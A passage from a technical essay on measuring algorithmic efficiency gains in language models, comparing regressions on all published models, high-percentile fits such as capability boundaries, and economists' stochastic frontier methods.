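The halving time T, in years, is therefore ln 2 / (r_N + r_D). Equivalently, 1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D, where T_N and T_D are the doubling times of effective parameters and effective data.

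In the March 2024 preprint, the point estimates for parameters were 0.068 for the exponent and 0.004 for the date coefficient, so r_N is about 0.06. For data, the exponent was 0.040 and the date coefficient 0.036, so r_D is 0.90. The sum is 0.96, which makes g about 2.6 and the halving time about 8.7 months. Nearly all of the measured progress in this fit is in the use of data.

Ho and colleagues also tried a simpler formula that uses only compute. It treats a model with a single parameter trained on 10^24 tokens as equal to one with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. No one trains models that lopsided, but the ratio of parameters to data in their sample still varied by more than five orders of magnitude. The compute-only fit gave an exponent on compute of 0.004 and a halving time of 1 to 5 months, which means efficiency improved between 5 and 4,000 times a year. This shows the weakness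 of using a ratio, since a fit that estimated almost no benefit from compute attributed nearly all the improvement to the date.

### The sample and the choice of formula

Ho and colleagues collected over 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. The losses came from three old benchmarks: Penn Treebank and two versions of WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. About 231 models had everything the regression needs, namely a perplexity, a publication date, a parameter count and the size of the training data. The main analysis used at most three models from any paper, because models from one paper share methods and are not independent evidence. (The paper's counts differ in places. An appendix gives 370 models with enough information, and the limit of three removed either 50 or 35 models.)

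"All published models" is already a selection. When a paper reported several models, Ho and colleagues kept those that differed in benchmark, differed greatly in size or used significantly different algorithms. They dropped some models from papers with ten or more, giving priority to those with the lowest perplexity in each category. They left out minor variants and ablations, which are versions with a component removed to see what it contributes. They also excluded distilled and pruned models, models that look up stored text, and models whose architecture came from an automated search, because they expected these to scale differently. Erdil and Besiroglu kept at most the top three models from each paper.

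So the regression describes the better results of the typical paper, not the average training run. Many of the runs that wasted the most compute were never in the data. This makes the contrast with the record method smaller than the names suggest, and it moves the fitted curve towards the efficiency frontier. It changes the slope only if papers became more or less selective over time. (Whether the mix of published models changed in other ways that bias the rate is a separate problem.)

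To choose a formula, Ho and colleagues compared 90 specifications, which combined 15 versions of the formula with six strengths of a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero. The versions differed in which coefficients could vary between benchmarks, whether progress applied to parameters, data or both, and whether the exponents could differ for transformers or change over time. For each specification, they removed one model from the data, fitted the formula to the rest, predicted the removed model's loss, and repeated this for every model.

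Their preferred version lets A and B differ between benchmarks but keeps the exponents and the date coefficients the same. Its average squared error was 0.0486, against 0.0485 for the best version, which has two more parameters and gives no single rate of progress. The same formula without any date terms had an error of at least 0.063, and the compute-only formula about 0.72. Including the date clearly helps to predict the loss of models left out of the fit. This is better evidence of progress than a falling line through records, because new records also occur in data with no trend. It is weak evidence for any exact rate, since formulas with different rates can predict almost equally well.

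### Results of the 2024 preprint

The preferred specification gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The figure of about 3 times a year comes from this estimate. Pooling the ten specifications that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months, which is equivalent to efficiency gains of between 1.6 and about 260 times a year. The wider interval reflects the uncertainty better because it includes some of the uncertainty about the formula.

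| Version | Halving time (months) | 95% interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred specification | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.7 |
| Ten best specifications pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 2.9 |
| Parameters and data in the best proportion | 8.6 | 4.5 to 14.5 | 2.6 |
| Irreducible loss E included | 8.8 | 4.2 to 18.7 | 2.6 |
| Allowance for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 | 2.8 |
| More models per paper, correlation modelled | 8.1 | 2.9 to 13.8 | 2.8 |
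| Repeated passes counted as data, unknown cases dropped | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 | 11 |
| Repeated passes counted as data, unknown cases set to one pass | 9.1 | 4.8 to 16.9 | 2.5 |

Most of these changes hardly matter. For example, the preferred specification sets E to zero because it could not be estimated precisely from the data, and putting it back adds less than half a month. The exceptions are the last two rows, which both count a training text again each time the model passes through it. They differ only in how they treat about 90 models for which the number of passes is unknown. Dropping those models gives 11 times a year, and assuming a single pass gives 2.5. Ho and colleagues considered the results broadly consistent because the intervals overlap. That is statistically fair, but changing only the treatment of incomplete records moved the central estimate more than fourfold.

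The regression also quickly loses precision as the sample shrinks. When Ho and colleagues fitted only the non-transformer models, a little over half of the data, the central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means the required compute rises. They also tested whether the pace changed by allowing different rates before and after a cutoff year. The estimated rate of progress was higher after every cutoff from 2016 to 2020, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, and the test could easily have missed smaller changes.

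### Why only the combined rate is significant

Neither date coefficient is statistically significant on its own, because both 95% intervals include zero (−0.058 to 0.032 for parameters and −0.002 to 0.080 for data). The interval for the compute halving time nevertheless excludes zero progress.

The reason is that the errors in the two coefficients offset each other. The data show fairly clearly that a later model has a lower loss than an earlier one with the same N and D. They do not show whether the later model made better use of its parameters or of its data, because either would lower the loss. A fit that credits more of the improvement to parameters has to credit less to data. For the sum of two estimates, the variance is

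Var(r_N + r_D) = Var(r_N) + Var(r_D) + 2 Cov(r_N, r_D)

and a strongly negative covariance can make the sum much more certain than either part. If r_N could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5 but the data required r_N + r_D to be 1, nobody could say which kind of efficiency had improved, yet g would be known exactly.

Ho and colleagues checked this by bootstrapping, which here meant drawing 1,000 random samples from the original data, with repeats, and fitting each one. When one date coefficient was high, the other tended to be low, and their sum was positive in 95.2% of the samples. Epoch AI later reported in an essay that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reassigned most of the gains from data to parameters, while the rate for compute was much more stable. The near-zero rate for parameters in the worked example therefore doesn't establish where progress came from.

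### A check at fixed performance

Ho and colleagues also tried an approach closer to the record method. They picked three well-known language models, collected others with a similar loss and fitted a line to log compute against date.

| Reference model | Range of losses | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
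| Gopher | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 | 3.3 |

(The text beside the chart speaks of 5 to 100 times less compute "per year", which does not fit these halving times. It may mean the fall over the whole period.)

The results lie on both sides of the regression's 8.4 months, but they are not estimates from record-setting models. The lines are ordinary least-squares fits to models within a range of losses, and the paper doesn't mention removing models that failed to set a record. The check drops the scaling law, but it doesn't show how dropping the inefficient models would change the estimate.

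Small differences in loss within these ranges also correspond to large differences in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that loss falls roughly as the twentieth root of compute. At that rate, moving from the top to the bottom of the GPT-2 range takes about 2.7 times the compute, and doing the same in the Gopher range takes about 75 times. If later models in the Gopher range tended to have lower losses than earlier ones, the line would understate progress considerably. If they tended to have higher losses, it would overstate progress.

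Ho and colleagues did not rely on this check, because the rate differed by a factor of 2.5 depending on the reference model and few later models had known compute. The version of the paper published at the NeurIPS conference supports their caution. It reports only two reference models, with halving times of 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi. Megatron-LM's halving time had dropped by more than three months, even though its range of losses was the same as before.

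### What a symmetric error assumes

The regressions treat models that do worse than the curve predicts the same way as models that do better. Erdil and Besiroglu explicitly assume a normally distributed error around zero, and Ho and colleagues minimise squared errors, which penalises both directions equally. The curve therefore runs through the middle of the data, and the regressions attribute both wasteful and very efficient training runs to chance, even if an efficient run shows what the best methods can do.

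Errors in measured performance may well be symmetric, but waste isn't, because nobody can use less compute than the best possible method requires. As in the invented example with eight models, constant waste doesn't change the estimated slope (here the constants A and B absorb it), but if waste grows over time, the estimate understates how fast the best methods improve.

Waste that varies with scale causes a different error. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the regression attributes part of the benefit of those methods to compute and underestimates the rate of progress. If developers with inferior methods compensate by using more compute, the regression underestimates the benefit of compute and overestimates the rate of progress.

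Ho now accepts this criticism of his own work. He writes in Epoch AI's essay that the model implicitly treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given date, which is "clearly false". He credits the economist Parker Whitfill with pointing out that the resulting bias could go in either direction, and that progress might be as much as 9 times slower than the paper estimated. This weakness matters more than the others because a larger sample of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

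### Revisions since 2024

The preprint's figures are no longer the latest from this dataset. In the conference version, the preferred specification gives a halving time of 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3), or an efficiency gain of about 3.9 times a year. Pooling the different versions of the formula gives 7.5 months, or 3 times a year. In the abstract, Ho and colleagues round the halving time to 8 months (90% interval about 2 to 22 months). Epoch AI's essay keeps the central estimate at 3 times a year and gives an interval from 1.5 to 64, based on updated data. It also notes that Whitfill found a code error that changed the numbers only slightly.

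The regression's upper limit is 64, so it does not rule out even MIRI's estimate of 57 times a year. The two results conflict less than their central estimates suggest, although they cover different periods and use different measures of performance.

Estimates from newer data tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe their 2025 results, based on benchmark scores, as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. In February 2026, Ho's best guess was that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

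The assumption that efficiency improves at the same rate at all scales has held up less well. The 2024 study's rate, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues warned that no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000 times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that, at the small scale of 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations it tested gave a combined gain of only about 7.9 times over the older LSTM design.

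## The case for fitting a high percentile of the data

Quantile regression is a compromise between a least-squares curve, which runs through the middle of the data, and a record line, which depends on a few models at the edge. The analyst picks a share, say 10%, and the method finds the line that leaves that share of models on its efficient side. The line stays near the edge, but every model counts towards the fit.

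### The asymmetric loss

Least squares minimises the sum of squared distances from the line. Quantile regression minimises a sum of plain distances, with different weights for points above and below. If y is the observed value, q is the line's value at that point and τ is the chosen percentile written as a fraction, the loss is

ρ(y − q) = τ × (y − q) if y is above the line

ρ(y − q) = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below it

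At τ = 0.9, a model one point above the line adds nine times as much to the pinball loss as a model one point below it.

Minimising this loss gives a percentile, as an example with ten models that have the same compute and different scores shows. With τ = 0.9, raising the line by a small amount d reduces the loss by 0.9d for each model above it and increases the loss by 0.1d for each model below. If two models are above the line and eight are below, raising it reduces the loss by 1.8d and adds 0.8d, so a higher line fits better. Once only one model is above, the reduction and the increase are both 0.9d, and raising the line further doesn't lower the loss. In general, the loss is smallest where τ times the number of models above the line equals (1 − τ) times the number below, which means that a share τ of the models lies below it.

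For a sloping line, the models above it must also have the same average date as the models below it, ignoring the few exactly on the line. If recent models were above the line more often than old ones, tilting it upwards would reduce the loss.

The best argument for fitting a percentile is that it resists bad data. The fit depends only on which side of the line each model falls, so moving a model further away on the same side changes nothing. If a model's compute is recorded as a thousand times too low, a running minimum treats that model as the record and discards every later model that used more, whereas a tenth-percentile line treats it as one more model on the efficient side.

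This protection disappears at extreme percentiles. With n models, at most n × (1 − τ) can lie above the line. For 50 models, any percentile above the 98th leaves none above, and the line rests on the outermost points like a ruler laid along the edge of the cloud. It then depends on about two models. (A least-squares line through the records is different again, since it passes through the middle of the records and leaves some of them outside.)

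### High performance or low compute

The efficient edge is a high percentile of performance among models with the same compute, but a low percentile of compute among models with the same performance. An analyst can fit either:

P = a + b log C + c t, at the 90th percentile of P

log C = a′ + b′ P − r t, at the 10th percentile of log C

The second version gives the yearly rate directly, since log g = r. In the first version, log g = c/b, as in the regressions on all models.

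A line fitted to a high percentile of performance at each level of compute need not match one fitted to a low percentile of compute at each level of performance, because a model can score unusually well for its compute without using unusually little compute for its score. Ordinary regression shows how large the disagreement can be. In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) regressed the error rate of image-recognition networks on compute and concluded that compute grows as the 9th power of performance (one divided by the error rate). Because compute explained only 43% of the variance, regressing compute on performance instead would have given a power of about 4 (0.43 × 9). Percentile lines have the same problem, which shrinks only when there is less scatter.

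### Slopes at different percentiles

In the example with eight models, the 10th-percentile line of compute falls by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 3.2), and the 90th-percentile line falls by 0.1 (a factor of 1.3). Every percentile below the 50th gives the efficient group's line and every percentile above it gives the ordinary group's, because half the models belong to each group.

If each year had one efficient model and nineteen ordinary ones, the 10th-percentile line would run through the ordinary models and fall by only 0.1 a year, even though the best methods were improving as fast as before. To find the efficient line, the analyst would have to choose a percentile below the 5th, which requires knowing roughly how rare good practice is.

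Real scatter is more continuous. Suppose that the scatter always has the same shape but its size s(t) can change:

log C = m(t) + s(t) × u

where m(t) is the median trend and u is a random term with a median of zero. The line at percentile τ is then m(t) + s(t) × u_τ, where u_τ is that percentile of u. If s stays constant, all the lines are parallel and the choice of percentile affects only their height. If s grows by k a year, their slopes differ by k times the difference in u_τ. With normally distributed scatter whose standard deviation grows by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, a median rate of 3 times a year becomes 4.0 times at the 10th percentile of compute and 2.2 times at the 90th.

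Fitting several percentiles is a useful check. Parallel lines suggest that the choice of models has little effect on the estimated rate, while lines that spread apart show that models near the efficiency frontier are improving faster than the rest, or that the compute data are getting less reliable.

Straight lines with different slopes must also cross somewhere. In the eight-model example, they cross a year and a half before the first models, and at any earlier date the "efficient" line would be above the ordinary one. This is harmless if nobody extrapolates that far back. If the lines cross within the range of the data, there are too few models near the edge or a straight line is the wrong shape.

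### Percentile fits in image recognition

Thompson and colleagues used a quantile fit only as a check. In the 2020 version they fitted the 10th percentile of the error rate, which they considered closer to the best performance possible with a given amount of compute. In that fit, the required compute grew as the 11th power of performance instead of the 9th. The difference is small given that the 95% interval around the 9 ran from 7 to 13.9, and that only about five of the 51 networks can lie below a 10th-percentile line. Compute here meant the number of operations in one pass through the network, not training compute.

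The revised version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* measures compute as the total number of operations used in training. The slope of log error against log compute is −0.084 (standard error 0.005) in the quantile regression and −0.082 (standard error 0.006) in the least-squares regression. So the best networks and the average ones improved with compute at practically the same rate.

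Neither comparison gives a yearly rate at the frontier, because Thompson and colleagues added the date only to the least-squares regressions. In the revised version, the coefficients are −0.022 for a year and −0.065 for a tenfold increase in compute, so g = 10^(0.022/0.065), or about 2.2 times a year. This estimate covers the whole sample and is close to the 2.5 that Erdil and Besiroglu found for the same task. The parallel lines against compute mean that the scatter is about as wide for networks that use a lot of compute as for those that use little, but it could still have widened over time.

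### Attainable accuracy for a given budget

The largest application of high-percentile fitting to language models is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026). They ask what accuracy a developer can expect from a given compute budget using current methods. Their main source is the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weights models that closed in March 2025. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones, covering models up to March 2026.

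Most of these models are fine-tuned versions of a much smaller number of base models. Each has the compute of its base model's initial training, so dozens or hundreds of models can share one compute figure. For each of six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues fitted the 98th percentile of the score as an S-shaped curve in z, the base-10 logarithm of compute:

q(z) = y0 + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here y0 is the score at very low compute, y0 + L is the ceiling, and β is at least zero, so more compute never lowers the curve. They call the curve a capability boundary.

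They also considered fitting the best score in each band of compute, but decided against it because the bands contain very different numbers of models. The highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few even when the models are no better, so a trend in the maximum could simply reflect changes in how many models people upload. Unlike a fitted maximum, a fitted percentile can also be checked by seeing whether about 2% of comparable models lie above the curve.

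Zhang and colleagues give an example of how far a single model can distort a maximum. Benchmaxx, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, scores 83% on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and 48% on hard mathematics problems. The next-best models built on the same base score 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but argue that several groups usually reproduce a real improvement, whereas an isolated high score may come from training on the test questions.

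The last argument for a high percentile is that a developer planning a budget needs to know what a competent team can reliably achieve, and the luckiest run ever is a poor guide to that. This is a good reason for developers to use a high percentile, but a weak one for regulators, whose threshold fails as soon as one developer gets below it. Among 5,000 models, 100 can lie above a 98th-percentile curve. The curve could still give a regulator the right rate of change if other developers copied each new technique after a steady delay, because it would then trail the record by a constant amount.

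### Testing the boundary on later models

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods: 2022 to June 2024, and each of the three quarters after that. They fitted the boundary in one period and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered.

Their main test is the coverage error, the share of new models at or below the old boundary minus the intended 98%. If 5% of the new models are above the boundary, the coverage error is −3 percentage points. On four benchmarks, the error stayed within 2 points of zero. The accuracies below come from a single fit to all periods.

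| Benchmark | What it tests | 98th-percentile accuracy at 10^24 FLOP | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Professional and academic knowledge | 56% | Stable |
| MUSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some advance, mainly early |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics problems | 54% | Advancing |

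Compute helps predict the boundary. Averaged over all benchmarks and periods, the absolute coverage error on later models was 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve and 3.6 points for a constant that ignores compute. The S-shaped curve also had a 21% lower pinball loss than the constant, and a more flexible curve did no better on later models.

The evidence for stability is weaker than it looks. With a target of 98%, a boundary drawn far above every model would have a coverage error of only 2 points. The test can detect newer models overtaking the boundary, but not a boundary that was too high to begin with. (The pinball loss does increase if the boundary is too high, but only slowly, because distance below the curve has a weight of just 0.02.)

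The fitting method makes a high boundary more likely. Zhang and colleagues replaced the sharp corner of the pinball loss with a smooth bend to make the calculation easier. This is mathematically the same as adding random noise with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points to every score before taking the percentile. If all models had the same score, the fitted boundary would be nearly 8 points above it. The effect is much smaller when the scores are widely scattered. Zhang and colleagues found that the amount of smoothing had little effect on the errors in later periods, but they report this test for only two benchmarks.

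Slow progress could also go unnoticed. If scores at a given compute were normally distributed, a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in every score would increase the share above the boundary from 2% to 4%, which would still count as stable. Each test compares neighbouring periods, and the later periods are only three months long, so four such improvements in a row could add up to more than one standard deviation in a year.

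The newer evaluations extend the comparison by another year. On most tasks, the best new models still scored below the boundaries fitted to the leaderboard, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. This makes a large unnoticed advance on the other benchmarks less likely, at least among open-weights models that use a single base model's compute.

The leaderboard's older version gave quite different results. On some benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics, the boundary rose sharply between the first two periods. By the third period all the benchmarks were saturated, and only MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, still showed a clear benefit from more compute. So whether a boundary appears stable can depend on how much higher scores on the benchmark can still go.

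### Why the boundaries do not give a yearly rate

A yearly rate requires the horizontal distance between two boundaries, which is the amount of compute that better methods save at the same score. Suppose the old and new curves have the same y0 and L. The scores are equal when a₁ + β₁z₁ = a₂ + β₂z₂, where 1 marks the old curve and 2 the new one. If β has not changed either, the saving is

z₁ − z₂ = (a₂ − a₁) / β

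orders of magnitude, whatever the score. Divided by the number of years between the curves, this is log g.

The mathematics boundary advanced mainly among models with a lot of compute, with little sign of improvement among those with less. The compute saving therefore depends on the score, and a single factor would average over very different cases. Zhang and colleagues found that more compute brought no gain in hard mathematics on frontier models. β is then close to zero, and the formula gives an arbitrarily large saving for even a small improvement. By contrast, in a check for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues compared record-setting models directly within two narrow ranges of capability and found that the compute needed fell by factors of 5 and 3 a year.

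Some of the advance in mathematics may also come from compute that the study leaves out, since it counts only the base model's initial training and not fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues found that this later training raises scores most in mathematics and instruction-following, the same two areas where the boundary moved.

They also looked for signs that test questions had leaked into training data by comparing 90 frontier models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition with their scores on an older test. Models released after the competition did slightly better than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). A modest effect is still possible, and the comparison provides little evidence about the small open models that make up most of the leaderboard.

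One of their percentile fits includes the date, but it uses the number of parameters instead of compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated 98th-percentile score on MATH Level 5 rises from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, where the boundary for a given amount of compute was stable, the estimate rises from 15% to 52%.

The most likely reason for this apparent conflict is that developers now train small models on far more text. A newer model with 13 billion parameters can use much more training compute than an older one of the same size, and if a fit leaves out the extra text, its benefit appears as an effect of the date. The fit also covers the whole dataset, whereas the stability tests compare one period with the next. Either way, converting the rise on MMLU-Pro into an efficiency gain requires knowing how much text each model was trained on.

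### Few models near the edge

Percentile lines need more data than averages do. The standard error of a percentile is √(τ(1 − τ)/n) divided by the density of the data at that point, and the density is low in the tails of a normal distribution. The table applies this formula to 200 models spread evenly over two years, with normal scatter in log compute (standard deviation 0.5 orders of magnitude).

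| Line fitted | Standard error of the slope (orders of magnitude a year) | 95% interval: yearly factor multiplied or divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| 50th percentile | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| 10th percentile | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 2nd percentile | 0.18 | 2.2 |

The 2nd-percentile row understates the error, because the formula assumes a large sample and only about four models would lie beyond that line. The scatter may also not be normal. If it came from wasted compute above a hard minimum, many models could lie close to that minimum. With exponentially distributed waste and the same standard deviation, the standard error at the 10th percentile would be 0.02, a third of the error for the average. The method's precision therefore depends on the cause of the scatter, which quantile regression can't identify. A 10th-percentile fit leaves 10% of models beyond the line whether they were unusually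 efficient or their compute figures were too low. Stochastic frontier models try to separate these two explanations.

Thousands of evaluations can still cover too few levels of compute. In the first leaderboard period, the base models that appear at least ten times account for 436 models, and 299 of those are built on Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. These 299 models provide good evidence about what fine-tuning can do with those two bases, but very little about how the boundary changes with compute, because they contribute only two compute figures. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the evaluation cost by choosing models spread across the range of compute.

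The sensitivity checks vary the smoothing and a small penalty on the coefficients but keep the percentile at the 98th, so they don't test how the results depend on that choice. Since the scatter may widen or narrow over time, fits at the 90th and 95th percentiles would show whether the stable boundaries are typical of good models or only of the top 2%.

Any percentile also depends on which models are in the sample. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the real boundary could be higher if an underrepresented family of models does better with the same compute. They chose most of the newly evaluated models by their number of likes on Hugging Face, the site that hosts them, so the newer models are not a random sample of all uploads. Adding weak models can also lower the line, even if they lie far below it. If 100 models have the same compute, two of them can lie above the 98th percentile. If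 hobbyists then upload 900 poor variants, 20 models can lie above it, and the line drops to around the twentieth-best model even though the best models are as good as before.

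## The case for modelling inefficiency and noise separately

Economists who compare firms have the same problem as researchers who compare AI models. Some firms get more output than others from the same labour and machinery, and their accounts contain errors. They have two families of methods for estimating best practice from such data. Envelope methods treat every shortfall from the best as inefficiency, as the record method does, while stochastic frontier analysis divides the shortfall into inefficiency and noise. The latter also leads to a simple rule for when a trend fitted to all models falls as fast as the efficiency frontier.

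### Envelope methods

The simplest envelope is the free disposal hull, which Deprins, Simar and Tulkens proposed in a 1984 study of post offices. It needs only one assumption, free disposability. For AI, this means that a developer who can reach a score with some amount of compute could also reach it with more, or reach a lower score with the same amount. A model's efficiency is then

θ = (least compute of any model that scored at least as high) / (the model's own compute)

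A model with θ = 0.25 used four times the necessary compute. If the comparison includes only models released by a given date, the numerator of θ is the running minimum in MIRI's calculation. The record method is therefore a free disposal hull recalculated at each date.

Data envelopment analysis (DEA) also compares each firm with blends of other firms. For a model o with compute C_o and score P_o, the analyst solves

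minimise θ, subject to Σ λ_j C_j ≤ θ C_o, Σ λ_j P_j ≥ P_o, Σ λ_j = 1 and every λ_j ≥ 0

where the λ_j are the weights of the observed models in the blend. Suppose one model scored 20 with 10^22 FLOP and another scored 40 with 10^24. Equal weights give a score of 30 for about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A third model that scored 30 with 8 × 10^23 FLOP lies on the free disposal hull, because no model with at least its score used less compute. In DEA its efficiency is only 0.63.

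Nobody can train half of each of two models the way a firm can run two plants side by side, so for AI the blending assumption amounts to a claim that returns to compute diminish. This is usually safe when compute is measured in FLOP. It is riskier on a logarithmic scale, because in the lower half of an S-shaped benchmark curve each tenfold increase in compute adds more points than the one before. The original version of DEA also assumed that doubling the inputs doubles the output. Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* that this doesn't suit language models. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes the doubling assumption.

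Noise is a more serious problem. Suppose that all developers use exactly the minimum compute and methods never improve, but the compute figures have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2). The envelope then gets worse with more data, because the lowest of 10 figures is about 3 times too low on average, the lowest of 100 about 6 times and the lowest of 1,000 about 9 times. *Estimation and Inference in Cross-Sectional, Stochastic Frontier Models* (Simar and Wilson, 2005) notes that for this reason DEA doesn't converge on the true frontier when errors go in both directions.

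Some economists dealt with outliers by letting a fixed share of firms lie beyond the frontier. In *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977) considered the choice of share essentially arbitrary. The same objection applies to choosing the 10th or the 2nd percentile for AI models. They also describe earlier work on American farm output in which the choice greatly affected the results. An envelope around every observation gave coefficients very different from those from least squares, but leaving out 2% or 3% of the observations brought the two sets reasonably close.

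### A frontier with two kinds of error

Aigner and colleagues proposed a model with two error terms in 1977, and Meeusen and van den Broeck proposed the same idea independently that year. For an AI model that reached performance P at date t, it is

log C = F(P, t) + v + u

Here F is the logarithm of the least compute needed with the best methods of the date. The noise v is as likely to be positive as negative, and the inefficiency u is never below zero. (Economists usually put output on the left and subtract u. Compute is a cost, so inefficiency adds to it.)

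In the standard version, v has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_v, and u follows the right half of a normal curve centred on zero, with scale σ_u. The model reduces to an ordinary regression on all models if σ_u is zero, and to an envelope, with every deviation counted as inefficiency, if σ_v is zero. The analyst can estimate the line's position from the data instead of choosing between these two cases in advance.

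The two errors add up to ε = v + u, whose density is

f(ε) = (2/σ) × φ(ε/σ) × Φ(λε/σ)

where σ² = σ_u² + σ_v², λ = σ_u/σ_v, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor φ is symmetric. The factor Φ shrinks the left side of the curve, which leaves a longer tail on the wasteful side. Maximum likelihood then finds the frontier, σ_u and σ_v that make the observed data most probable.

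This gives an estimate of how much of each model's deviation is waste. Suppose σ_u and σ_v are both 0.4 orders of magnitude. If a model's recorded compute is ten times the frontier value, its expected waste is only about 0.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3.3, and the rest is probably noise. If a model's recorded compute is a third of the frontier value, its expected waste is still positive, at about 0.16 orders of magnitude, whereas an envelope would have treated that model as the frontier.

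These figures for single models are rough, and collecting more models doesn't make them precise. *Efficiency Analysis with Stochastic Frontier Models using Popular Statistical Softwares* (Nguyen, Sickles and Zelenyuk, 2021) lists this among the main drawbacks of observing each firm only once. This imprecision matters less for a rate of progress, which depends on the trend in average waste.

### When all models give the same rate as the frontier

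Suppose the frontier is a straight line that falls by r orders of magnitude a year, and average inefficiency is μ:

log C = a + bP − rt + v + u

The average of u can be moved into the constant:

log C = (a + μ) + bP − rt + (v + u − μ)

The term in brackets now averages zero, so least squares gives the correct value of r. The line fitted to all models runs parallel to the frontier, μ above it. Aigner and colleagues noted that least squares estimates every coefficient correctly except the intercept. An analyst therefore doesn't need a frontier method if they only want the rate of progress and have good reason to believe that average waste is constant.

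Now let average inefficiency be μ + dt, so that it grows by d a year among models with the same performance:

log C = (a + μ) + bP − (r − d)t + (v + u − μ − dt)

The whole-sample rate is r − d, which is too low by d. If waste is shrinking, d is negative and the rate is too high. In the eight-model example, r is 0.5 and average waste grows by 0.2, so the line through all eight models falls by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a year.

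The rule also shows how fast waste would have to grow to explain the whole gap between the two estimates. The fit to all published models gives about 3 times a year, and MIRI's median for record-setting models is 16. The average model's excess over the frontier would therefore have to increase 5.3-fold every year, or about 65-fold over the two and a half years of MIRI's data. To explain MIRI's weighted mean of 57, it would have to increase 19-fold a year, or about 1,600-fold over the same period. Such increases are hard to believe, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in period and performance measure, and from record lines that start with a wasteful model.

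The standard stochastic frontier model doesn't correct for growing waste, because it assumes that u has the same distribution at every date. *A Model for Technical Inefficiency Effects in a Stochastic Frontier Production Function for Panel Data* (Battese and Coelli, 1995) removed this restriction by letting the year affect both the frontier and the inefficiency. It used 125 observations of 14 rice farmers in the Indian village of Aurepalle over ten years. The frontier rose by about 1.4% a year, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The coefficient of the year in the inefficiency equation was −0.57, with a standard error of 0.60, which suggests that farmers were getting closer to best practice. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, although a joint test showed that age, schooling and year together affected inefficiency.

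A falling compute frontier and growing waste are hard to separate because both change average output. Without noise, the edge of the data would distinguish them, because a falling frontier moves the edge down, while growing waste leaves it in place and stretches the tail above it. Noise blurs the edge, and Battese and Coelli state that the separation then relies on the assumed distribution of the inefficiency.

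An analyst who assumes the wrong frontier could also find growing waste where there is none. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. The frontier would then hardly move at low scores, so if the analyst imposed the same r at all scores, later models with low scores would seem increasingly wasteful.

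### The Malmquist index

Economists use the Malmquist index, which bears the name of the Swedish statistician Sten Malmquist, to split a firm's change in productivity into movement of the frontier and movement relative to it. For a fixed score, let C be the compute a developer used and R the frontier compute, at dates 1 and 2. Then

C₁/C₂ = (R₁/R₂) × [(R₂/C₂) / (R₁/C₁)]

The factor R₁/R₂ is the improvement in best practice, and the factor in square brackets is the change in the developer's efficiency relative to best practice. In the eight-model example, the ordinary developer's compute fell 2-fold between the first year and the fourth, because the frontier improved 32-fold while the developer's efficiency relative to it fell 16-fold. For the average of all models, compute fell 8-fold, because relative efficiency fell 4-fold. In logarithms, this is the same subtraction as r − d.

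Firms differ in size as well as efficiency, and AI models differ in score. The general index therefore compares both observations with the frontier of each date and takes the geometric mean of the two results. (Economists call the second factor "catching up", but it is unrelated to catch-up progress in AI.)

The total, C₁/C₂, doesn't depend on where the analyst puts the frontier. If an error in one record makes R₂ three times too low, the measured movement of the frontier is three times too large and the measured change in relative efficiency is three times too small. So a bad frontier estimate can make an ordinary improvement look like rapid progress in best practice while most developers fall behind.

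### Partial frontiers

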